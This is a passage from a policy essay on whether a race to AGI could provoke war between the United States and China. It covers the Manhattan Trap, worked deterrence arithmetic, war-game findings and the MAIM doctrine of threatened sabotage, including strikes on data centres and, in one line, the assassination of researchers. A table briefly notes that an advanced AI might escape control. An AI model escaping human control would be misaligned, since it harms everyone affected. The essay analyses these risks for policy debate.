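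Kokotajlo would rather have both countries check on each other. He told Rodriguez that trust and goodwill would not be enough, because each side would suspect the other of running a hidden data centre. An agreement would need to track the great majority of the world's AI chips, so that any hidden ones were too few to matter. He thought it fairly easy to establish where the chips are and whether they are switched on, but it would take more research to tell whether they are training a new model or running an old one, and to do so without exposing state secrets. In a later scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", which he discussed with Lawfare, the United States and China make their AI research transparent to each other to avoid a race.

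## Would a rival state attack to stop AGI?

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner published his essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress establish a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A month later, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that such a race would defeat its own purpose. Its reasoning was that if superintelligence would be so decisive that the United States must have it first, it would also be decisive enough for China or Russia to attack before the United States built it.

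Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, say the idea has not yet had much influence on US military or industrial policy. They cite the commission's proposal as a sign of how firmly Americans have come to believe that a race is under way. But they see little evidence so far that China is bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American crash programme might start the race that the commission wanted the US to win.

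### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman borrow two assumptions from people who favour an AI race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. They make no forecast of their own about AI. Anyone who rejects either assumption has little reason to race. Katzke and Futerman then ask what a rival government with the same beliefs would do.

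A decisive advantage would require a sudden leap in military capability. If capability rose gradually, other states could keep up by building their own systems, or use threats and force to halt the leader's project in time. Superintelligence would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that now protects China and Russia from the United States. Chinese or Russian leaders who expected to lose that protection would see an American project as a threat to their existence. Some advocates have given them reason to see it that way. Katzke and Futerman quote an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

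Katzke and Futerman think a rival might choose a limited attack, because an all-out nuclear war would be as bad for it as American superintelligence. The rival could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, gambling that the United States would limit its reply. It would need to destroy only enough to remove the American lead. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack pre-emptive, though "preventive" is the correct term.

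They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. Rivals might not grasp how important superintelligence is, but this contradicts the assumption that governments understand its importance. The project might stay secret, but they think it would be too large to hide. Or rivals might believe they can win, which implies that the race is close and the United States could lose.

Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because they expect to copy the research and put it to better use. An attack would then cut off the work they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. Mueller's point doesn't refute the logic of the trap, which assumes that governments regard being first as decisive, but it suggests that China may not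 share that belief.

The commission might also reply that it asked for AGI, whereas Katzke and Futerman write about superintelligence. They accept that a country might gain from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, and that its rivals could probably keep up if the change were gradual. A programme to build AGI of this kind would alarm other states less, but a race to build it would also be harder to justify, since coming second would do limited harm.

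Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint as long as the other also shows restraint, whereas each government in OpenAI's countries plan would have done better by paying regardless of what the other did. Suppose, for illustration, that a country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, both countries racing at 1, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If the chance that its rival holds back is *q* in its estimate, holding back has an expected value of 4*q* and racing has an expected value of 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better when *q* is above one half.

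Katzke and Futerman give three reasons why racing alone should be worth less than mutual restraint: the rival might attack, the winner might lose control of its AI, and the few people who did control it could use it to end democracy at home. Someone who dismissed these dangers would value racing alone more than mutual restraint, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

Even people who accept the dangers need a way to raise *q* above one half. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could do this because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That claim was strong in 2024 but looks weaker now, because the companies that may be closest to superintelligence also sell their models to the public. Inspectors would therefore face the secrecy problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

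### The commitment problem in numbers

*The Manhattan Trap* explains why a rival would be afraid, but frightened states often make deals. In a 1995 article on the causes of war, James Fearon gave one reason a deal may be impossible, which is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping it. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this commitment problem could lead to war over AGI when one state is rising.

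Two states dispute something worth 1 a year, such as control of a strait. Each values next year's benefit at 0.9 of this year's, the following year's at 0.81, and so on. The whole prize is therefore worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

One of the states will have AGI next year. The other expects that a war now would, on average, win it half the prize for good, which is worth 5 minus the cost of the war. If it waits, the most its rival can offer is all of this year's benefit, worth 1. Once the rival has an AGI that is decisive, the weaker state gets nothing. Attacking is better than waiting if

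5 − cost > 1

so a war pays if it costs less than 4. Both states would be better off splitting the prize peacefully for ever, because they would save the cost of fighting. But the state with AGI would have no reason to honour the split next year, and both of them know it.

Leaders would not be certain that AGI will be decisive. Let the war cost 2, so that attacking is worth 3, and let *p* be the chance that AGI is decisive. If it isn't, the balance of power stays the same, and the weaker state could still fight next year for 3. Its rival would have to leave it at least that much, which is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 today. Attack pays if

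3 > 1 + 2.7 × (1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above about 26%. The same calculation at other costs gives these thresholds:

| Cost of war | Attack pays if the chance that AGI is decisive exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 4 | never |

The risk of nuclear retaliation favours peace because it raises the expected losses from war. Suppose retaliation would inflict a loss of 100 on the attacker, ten times the value of the whole prize. A 2% chance of retaliation then adds 2 to the attacker's expected loss from war, doubling it to 4. At that level, attacking is not worthwhile even for a government that is certain AGI will be decisive.

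A government that doubts AGI will be decisive has less reason to attack. If it puts that chance, *p*, at 10% and the loss from war at 2, it expects a payoff of about 3.4 from waiting and 3 from attacking. Even if that estimate of *p* is too low, it keeps the government from attacking until the AGI arrives.

The speed of the change also matters. If AGI would reduce the value of fighting for the weaker state from 3 now to 2.5 next year, waiting would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25, so the state would still prefer to wait. Attacking becomes the better choice only if the value of fighting falls below about 2.2 within a single year. If the same loss of power took ten years, each year's concessions could make up for that year's decline.

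These numbers count defeat only as the loss of a prize, but Katzke and Futerman have in mind governments that fear for their survival. Suppose that a decisive AGI would also make the weaker state lose another 10, equal to the value of the prize. A government certain of this outcome would get −9 by waiting, so it would fight if the expected damage from war were below 14. If the war did 2 in damage without retaliation, and retaliation again did 100, the government would accept up to a 12% chance of retaliation. Nuclear weapons would still restrain it, but much less than in a dispute over a strait.

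### Reasons to expect restraint

Burdette and Demelash listed the factors that push states towards preventive attack and applied them to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper. The abstract of a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports on three scenarios. They think war is unlikely in absolute terms, and conclude that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

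If the United States had AGI and China were a year behind, the United States might attack first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, the country that is behind does. One plausible reason for the leader to attack is that it has something definite to protect and perhaps better weapons, while a country without AGI has to act on a guess about the future. The danger of such an attack would then last until a second country had AGI.

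The newsletter Import AI asked whether the race makes war more likely and answered, with the RAND research in mind, "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". In the example above, an adviser who persuaded a government to raise its estimate of *p* from 10% to 30% would lead it to attack instead of wait. The newsletter called this a trap for people who work on AI policy, because the obvious answer, telling officials the truth, carries this risk. But a government kept ignorant could discover the importance of AGI in the middle of a crisis, when it would have little time to think of anything except force.

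An attack might also fail. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also argues that spies probably couldn't supply intelligence reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for when to strike. An attack on a few key sites would be easier, but it would cause a shorter delay, and the victim would rebuild with greater urgency.

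Nuclear deterrence is the most important of these restraints, and Fearon argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AGI would not remove it. His technical case, described earlier, is that no state could be confident of a disarming strike. He also argues that an economy transformed by AGI would not bring the military dominance that wealth once did. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and about 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny next to either. Before 1945 it would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power. Its nuclear weapons now make it very dangerous to invade, and the United States, despite its enormous advantage in wealth and warheads, has not even persuaded it to stop building them.

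According to Fearon, the larger and stronger side usually wins a conventional war, but a confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker side that cares more can outbid a stronger one. AGI might make the American army much better, but China could still threaten American cities over something it considered vital. Even a perfect missile shield would leave China other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon, such as smuggling in bombs or using a nuclear-powered torpedo like the one Russia has developed.

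If Fearon is right, a preventive attack makes little sense, because AGI is unlikely to be decisive and the victim can still retaliate. He sees a smaller danger in an intense crisis, when AGI might make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed and each side might therefore fear that the other was about to attack. He thinks a cold-blooded attack is much less likely.

Rendall and colleagues are less confident that anyone can judge what superintelligence could do. They borrow an analogy from two other scholars, who compare humans speculating about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that discussing policy would be pointless if an AGI had unlimited powers. If it could do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational course would be to destroy all such research everywhere at once, and nobody should want even their own government to have it. That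 is a good reply to someone who wants to race to build such a machine, but it is less useful against a frightened general. Fearon offers the conclusion as a reason to set the scenario aside, while the general may decide that the research really should be destroyed.

Because a rival's AI is hard to measure, there is a risk of war even if no system is decisive. Rendall and his co-authors warn that two countries could go to war because each believed it had a good chance of winning. One might be much weaker than it knew if the other had secretly broken into its military computers.

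These arguments suggest that a deliberate attack to stop AGI is unlikely while leaders are unsure of its effects and fear retaliation. A government might still attack if it became convinced that it faced ruin. The evidence presented so far doesn't show how close any government is to believing that.

### Whether speed would help

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps draws on the years from 1945 to 1962 to argue for a faster, more open race to AGI. In those years the United States and the Soviet Union understood little about each other's capabilities and intentions, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She fears that a long approach to AGI would bring more crises like these.

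Kreps also expects AGI to make crises safer once it exists. Governments could use it to simulate the economic effects of sanctions, the reaction inside a country to a blockade, or the chance that a proxy war would spread. She thinks most crises escalate because opponents misread each other. If rival governments ran similar simulations, they would better understand how the other side would interpret a move. But this could go wrong if the systems shared a flaw, and she accepts that governments might trust their output too much.

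Her argument depends on governments and competing companies seeing test results, the scale of training runs and other signs of progress, though not the code. In a fast, secret race, power would still shift suddenly, and rivals would not have a clear view of each other's progress. She concedes that a country could lose out if it revealed its progress while its rival did not, and proposes that both disclose more in small steps. She also thinks full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so the race she would like to speed up might still seem slow to many laboratory leaders.

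In the same collection, Miles Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. He thought this pace would leave no time to develop the kinds of hotlines, treaties and habits of restraint that the nuclear powers developed over decades. He feared, among other crises, a "flash war", named after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated weapons on both sides could respond to one another and do severe damage before anyone understood what was happening.

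Mueller considers accidental war improbable and cites strong historical evidence that leaders start wars deliberately. That evidence comes from wars in which people gave the orders, so it may not apply well to weapons that respond automatically. Mueller is also less alarmed than Brundage because he doubts that AGI will appear before the 2030s and thinks armies and economies will take several more years to absorb it.

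The worked example supports part of each view. In a fast race, the weaker state loses more power in any one year and so has a stronger reason to attack, but a slow race allows more years in which a false alarm might push its estimate of *p* over the threshold. Kreps would be right if governments could watch each other's progress and AGI's military effects came slowly. Her case is much weaker if an intelligence explosion happens inside a laboratory, where outsiders couldn't see how far or how fast it had progressed.

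Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a policy that does not depend on whether a rival would attack. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, however fast AI progresses. A country that could survive coming second in the race to AGI would have less reason to attack, and one that could recover from an attack would be a less tempting target. China could still see some of these preparations as aggressive.

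### Taiwan and the spread of smaller wars

AGI may be most likely to contribute to a great-power war by worsening an existing dispute. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and the United States arms the island and might fight to defend it. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war, because of the island's chip factories.

Taiwan's chip factories would also be a tempting target for a preventive attack. Katzke and Futerman include chip plants among the places a rival might strike, and hitting one in Taiwan would hurt American AI without attacking American soil. A blockade might do the same with less violence. However, chips already installed in American data centres would keep running. If a laboratory were a few months from superintelligence, cutting off new chips would probably be too late to stop it, so a government that wanted to use Taiwan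 this way would have to act early, when the evidence about AGI was weakest.

A war that began for other reasons could also lead to attacks on AI. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan's future, either country might attack the other's AI industry to put pressure on it or weaken its economy. Laboratories would then be targets even if neither government had thought about AGI when the war began. Shelters and guarded data centres would matter as much in this case as in a preventive attack.

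It is hard to tell whether better AI would make China more likely to invade. Fearon thinks it could help China find and destroy American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack. But he guesses that AI would favour the defender on balance, because an invader has to expose itself by crossing open ground, where better sensors would make it easier to hit. Each side might also suspect the other of having hacked its equipment. A commander who can't be sure the missiles will work has a reason to wait, which Fearon calls a mild force for peace.

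A war between great powers might also begin with a smaller conflict elsewhere. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether researchers have neglected this route. They include civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states, and cite 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. They find six outside states involved in Sudan, and say that opposing great powers now back India and Pakistan for the first time.

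They break the danger into four parts: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join on opposite sides, how often that creates pressure to escalate, and how often the great powers fail to calm things down. Multiplying these gives the risk:

risk = wars × involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation)

Even a small change in the last factor can matter. Suppose, for illustration, that great powers defuse 95% of dangerous confrontations. If AI reduced that rate to 90%, the risk of failing to defuse one would double from 5% to 10%.

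Kempkey and colleagues think AI could make crises harder to de-escalate. Automated weapons would shorten the time for decisions, and convincing fake video could undermine communication. They think no Cold War proxy war became a direct war between the superpowers because of careful management, which sometimes barely succeeded and which relied on having hours to decide and on each side knowing the other's nuclear red lines.

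They judge that an increase in smaller wars would probably raise the risk of great-power war as AI advances. They say explicitly that they are not estimating the size of that rise, and they give no figure for the risk of great-power war itself. Their argument is mainly about AI weapons and propaganda rather than AGI, but it is relevant to AGI because leaders already at odds over Sudan or the South China Sea would be more likely to assume the worst about a secret data centre.

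### What players did in war games

No government has faced a rival on the verge of AGI, so researchers have asked people to act out the situation. The largest published body of evidence comes from a role-playing game called "Intelligence Rising". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) analyses 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted almost 200 hours in total.

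At least four teams play governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent. They compete for researchers, data and computing power while the game's AI advances towards what the organisers call "radically transformative AI". For the study, an expert in drawing out judgements questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen.

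In the games, companies usually sided with their home governments, so the players split into an American and a Chinese bloc. According to the facilitators, a race often ended with the winner about to deploy its AI and the losing bloc using military force to stop it. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the trap that Katzke and Futerman describe. But teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so many games produced several winners and no monopoly.

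Players stole model weights or research secrets more routinely than they used force, and the facilitators list such theft among the most common events in all the games. Taiwan came up often, and when players used military force before the final stage, they mostly used it there. But what happened there did not usually decide the outcome, and cutting the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it.

Good endings to the games almost always required co-operation between rivals. Players found this hard, and many deceived one another even after agreeing to slow down and concentrate on safety. The facilitators came to believe that success depends on an agreement that protects the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. They became more willing to accept China "winning" if such an agreement were in place. But the commitment problem makes such promises hard to believe, and Gruetzemacher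 and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not studied these agreements enough. After running the games, the facilitators were also much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI.

RAND's "Day After" exercises have a narrower purpose. Participants play the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. A simulated national security adviser leads a two-hour discussion of an alarming development in AI, and the group recommends a response. Girven, writing for the RAND team, reported 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of participation by policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry. That is about 13 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* gives a later total of hundreds of runs.

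The reports on these exercises, both titled *Infinite Potential*, each cover one scenario. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe "Two Moonshots", and Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) cover four runs of "Robot Insurgency". Each session produces advice to an imaginary president and doesn't play out whether war follows. The exercises can help the US government prepare for a crisis, but they can't test whether China would attack, because all the participants play American officials.

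Intelligence Rising lets players attack, but its results can't be turned into a probability of war. The 43 games shared a design and a small group of facilitators, so they are not independent trials. One of the game's stated purposes is to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI, and a game in which little happened would not serve that purpose well. The findings also come from what three people remembered and considered important.

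Both of the main restraints in the worked example are weaker in a game. Players know from the start that AI will transform the world because that is part of the rules, whereas real leaders might not believe it until it is too late to attack. Players also face no real destruction if the other side retaliates. In addition, games compress years of diplomacy into an afternoon, which leaves less room for the delay and second thoughts that have ended real crises.

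The games are better evidence of which moves people think of than of which moves leaders would make. Many players independently found theft attractive and agreements fragile, and were tempted to use force once they were losing. Real governments may react in some of the same ways, but the facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch quickly between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. Their portrayals of Chinese leaders who fear for their nuclear deterrent are probably even less reliable.

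## Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The threat of attack by rival states might deter anyone from starting an AGI project. "Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes this case. It describes an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, under which any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt had been chief executive of Google; and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, a podcast from the same month).

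The idea of attacking data centres predates MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *TIME* for an international ban on frontier AI development, with member countries willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. Unlike this ban, MAIM can begin without a treaty because each state acts to protect itself. Its proponents hope that agreements will follow.

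They also claim that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position, because each could cripple the other's projects. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article for general readers, they are more cautious and expect MAIM to become the default as nations recognize the possibility. MAIM is therefore both a forecast and a recommendation, and some objections apply to only one of these.

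### Why rivals would react

Hendrycks and his co-authors think that a state's rivals lose whether or not the state can control its superintelligence. If it can, the state may invent new weapons faster than anyone can counter them. Amadori and colleagues quote the paper's comparison of such a state to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If it can't, the AI threatens everyone, including the state's allies. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure anyone, because of the commitment problem. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models.

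They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", their name for AI research that runs without people, as distinct from the AI-assisted research that laboratories do now. Like Aschenbrenner, they think it could make a lead of a few months decisive. This is their answer to Wildeford and Delaney, who doubted in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that either the United States or China would get far enough ahead to dominate the other. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind in 2025, and thought it could very probably steal an American model.

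Critics also disagree with Hendrycks about who the aggressor would be. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is unilateral and coercive, and that sabotage would be self-defence. But a government whose companies are training commercial models may not think it is bidding for dominance. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the world treats AI training as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as outrageous.

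Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change, since nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but the world saw what nuclear weapons could do only after they destroyed two cities. An equally convincing demonstration of superintelligence might come too late for deterrence to work.

### How the threat is supposed to work

Suppose country A discovers that country B has started handing its AI research over to thousands of AI agents. A protests and asks for inspections. If B refuses, A spies more and covertly disrupts B's training runs, then launches open cyberattacks, then physically attacks data centres or their power supply. The last stage is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. B can stop at any stage, and each stage shows that A is willing to go further. Oscar Delaney's review of the debate for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS)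 also lists the assassination of leading researchers, as a step between covert sabotage and missile strikes.

If B foresees all this, it will expect to spend billions on a project it can't finish, so it has little reason to begin. A then never has to carry out its threat. Because B can threaten A in the same way, both develop AI more slowly and monitor each other. Hendrycks and Khoja want this to last only some years, until the two countries can verify a more stable arrangement.

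A small calculation with invented numbers shows how good the sabotage has to be. Let a monopoly on superintelligence be worth 10 to B, let slower, shared development be worth 4, and let the race cost 1. If sabotage would end the project with probability *s*, B races when

10 × (1 − *s*) − 1 > 4

so the threat deters B only if *s* is above 50%.

The RAND critics object that a country that halts its AI development loses its programme, which is about all it would lose in an attack. In the example, holding back is then worth 0 instead of 4, so sabotage has to succeed more than 90% of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to aim their threats at especially risky methods, such as recursion, to push rivals towards safer ones. A country that complied would keep most of its AI industry, so holding back would be worth well above 0.

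David Abecassis raised a related problem in *Refining MAIM* (2025), part of a MIRI series in which, MIRI notes, authors speak only for themselves. "Superintelligence Strategy" describes the prize as permanent dominance and the penalty for losing as subjugation or death. If a monopoly is worth 100 instead of 10, with the other numbers as before, sabotage has to work more than 95% of the time to deter the leader. Higher stakes give a rival more reason to attack, but they also give the leader more reason to risk racing. Abecassis concedes that leaders usually dislike risk, and that a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them even where the expected payoff favours racing.

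### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately echoes MAD, the mutual assured destruction that has kept nuclear powers from attacking one another. Wildeford and Delaney listed seven conditions that make MAD work and found that threatened sabotage does not clearly meet any of them.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Threatened sabotage of AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A nuclear attack, which is unmistakable | Gradual progress with no obvious threshold |
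| **Visibility** | Warning in time to react | Sites may be hidden, and a model's abilities are hard to judge |
| **Attribution** | Clear who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| **Survival of the means to respond** | Very likely | Unknown |
| **Success of the response** | Very likely | Uncertain, since the victim can rebuild |
| **Control of the weapon** | Warheads do not launch themselves | An advanced AI might escape control |
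| **Shared understanding** | Both sides know the rules | Few people know the idea |

Hendrycks and Khoja reject much of this comparison. MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it is complete. A state therefore doesn't need to have weapons that can survive a first strike or to know who attacked it. They also point out that MAD has lasted even though its assumptions have often been strained.

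Their reply deals fairly well with attribution and survival. The risk of losing control of AI may even strengthen their case, since it gives every country a reason to object to a reckless project. But a state still needs to see what its rival is doing, know when to act, and be able to stop the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This parallel is closer than MAD but less reassuring. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, years of sabotage and killings did not end its programme, and the United States and Israel eventually went to war with Iran.

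Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, because the other could always strike back, whereas MAIM requires each side to stay ready to strike first.

### Seeing a rival's progress

A government can't punish a project it doesn't know about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe one another's progress than Hendrycks and his co-authors admit. (Hendrycks edits the magazine, and his centre funds it.) Even a laboratory's own test results can become outdated, because a model's abilities can grow after training, when developers refine it or give it better tools. Abecassis notes that developers can't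 always predict the result. A foreign government has to rely on stolen documents and the opinions of people who may be wrong.

"Superintelligence Strategy" suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to detect a rival's violation but can get them only by threatening to punish a violation it can't yet detect. The state could avoid this by threatening something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, until the rival let inspectors in. He thinks this would be unprecedented, and that states would have reason to resist it as blackmail.

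Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on important foreign technology without any new doctrine, and that security at most laboratories is remarkably lax. They agree that poor visibility could lead to an early or mistaken attack, but say that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is true, but a government that has prepared an attack and promised to carry it out may find an ambiguous report harder to ignore.

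The reply is more convincing about how visibility could improve. Hendrycks and Khoja mention ways to verify where chips are and to use AI in data centre inspections. They think governments will adopt such tools quickly only if they have a strong reason, which fear of sabotage could provide. Inspections could also let states agree on more detailed restrictions than spies could check.

### Choosing a line

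In a comment quoted by Abecassis, Hendrycks gave "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example of a red line. He thought such a recursion would probably take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it.

Abecassis fears it could be too fast for that. Even if it took months, a state that waited for this line to be crossed would be acting at almost the last possible moment. A laboratory could also move from permitted to forbidden work simply by giving its existing agents a different job, since AI that writes software for paying customers can also write software for AI research.

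A leading state could also advance in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Abecassis calls this "salami slicing", as do Wildeford and Delaney. OpenAI's agents, for example, already complete some research tasks on their own while people direct the work. As the agents' share of the work grows, there may be no particular day on which the company's research becomes autonomous.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. Delaney adds that NATO has never specified what a Russian aircraft would have to do before an ally shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would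 shoot.

In both examples, though, the defender can easily see the power cut or the aircraft in Polish airspace, and only the response is in doubt. With AI, the defender may not know whether the event has happened. Hendrycks and Khoja do accept that a line can be too vague. They agree that a rival threatened with sabotage at the arrival of "AGI" would not know what to avoid.

Abecassis would solve the problem by drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Foreign governments could see a violation and have plenty of time to respond. This would delay many of the benefits of AI and forbid what the United States and China are now doing as fast as they can.

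### Stopping a dispersed project

Hendrycks and his co-authors think AI projects are easy targets. Frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. The supply of advanced chips is also fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protecting the data centres and the chip supply would take a lot of time and effort, and would make whoever tried it less competitive.

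Critics expect sabotage to cause delay at most. Developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice interference and return to a saved copy of the model. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can rebuild data centres, move its work elsewhere or spread training over many sites. Abecassis cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Although it was a success by the standards of such attacks, it probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he knows of, including one based on "AI 2027", the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but neither stopped the other.

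Suppose that a project is 18 months from superintelligence, that its speed is proportional to its computing power, and that it can't replace computers it loses. Destroying 11% of its computers would then delay it by about two months. Destroying a quarter would delay it by six months, and destroying half would delay it by 18. A real victim would rebuild, so the delays would be shorter.

Even a delay could matter, however, because the weaker state fears the gap between the two countries. If China were six months behind, a six-month delay to the American project would let it catch up. A reader who defended the paper in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article argued that stealing a model would count as a maiming attack because it would also narrow the gap. But the leader could restore the gap by sabotaging its pursuer in return. Both would then reach AGI later, perhaps after years of attacks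 on each other, and the delay alone wouldn't prevent a war when it ended.

### Escalation

Sabotage could start the war it is meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. If American leaders expected China to back down, they would have no reason to slow their own AI development.

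Mazarr and his RAND colleagues also warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They worried that a state reaching superintelligence before its rivals attack may be able to block the attack, which gives it a reason to develop superintelligence as fast as possible. Its rivals know this, so they have a reason to strike early on weak evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja think gradual escalation would reduce this danger. By starting with small acts of sabotage, a state would show a rival how seriously it took the rival's project and leave time to negotiate before anyone used missiles. If the rival continued anyway, its intentions would be clear.

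This argument fits poorly with the claim that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution. Sabotage can slow a project without anyone knowing who did it, but it can't serve as a warning unless the victim knows who was responsible and why. An American laboratory whose training run failed might suspect China, a criminal gang or its own software. Even if it identified Chinese hackers, it might think they were there to steal. States already hack one another constantly, so the lower stages of escalation are hard to distinguish from routine hacking. The higher stages are clearer warnings, but they are also the most likely to lead to war.

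For IAPS, Delaney estimated how likely the whole scheme is to work, using the case of an American lead. He put a 70% chance on China expecting an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he thought there was a 60% chance that it would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months. If that happened too, he gave a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together,

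0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

which is his estimate of the chance that MAIM restrains the United States. The same figures imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China acts and the United States does not back down. Delaney doesn't draw out this second number, and it would include outcomes short of war, such as a race that continues under attack. All three inputs are one analyst's guesses. Still, on these guesses a confrontation is about two-thirds as likely as success, which is a poor ratio for a policy meant to keep the peace.

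### What it asks of secrecy and shelter

MAIM works only if rivals can see and damage each other's AI projects, so most of the precautions that developers have considered would provoke rivals. Aschenbrenner wanted laboratories to secure their secrets so that the United States could keep its lead, but under MAIM that lead invites sabotage. A bunker for the core scientists would look like preparation for a breakout. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid defences that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and would treat as hostile a rival that fortified its projects and refused to negotiate.

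Delaney describes what a government might do if it wanted MAIM to work. It would build data centres far from towns and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. It would also stop short of "level 5" security, the strictest grade, because rivals that can break in through the network have less need to use missiles. A government that preferred to race would fortify its data centres, learn to train models across many sites and threaten severe retaliation.

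The advice to leave some gaps in security is hard to combine with another aim of "Superintelligence Strategy", keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. A laboratory would need security good enough to stop criminals but not the Chinese state. Anthropic's security standard of May 2025 comes close, since it excluded state programmes that target the company from the threats it covered. But Anthropic was describing what it could manage at the time. It is hard to imagine a company telling its investors, or a president telling voters, that they had deliberately left their most valuable technology open to Chinese hackers.

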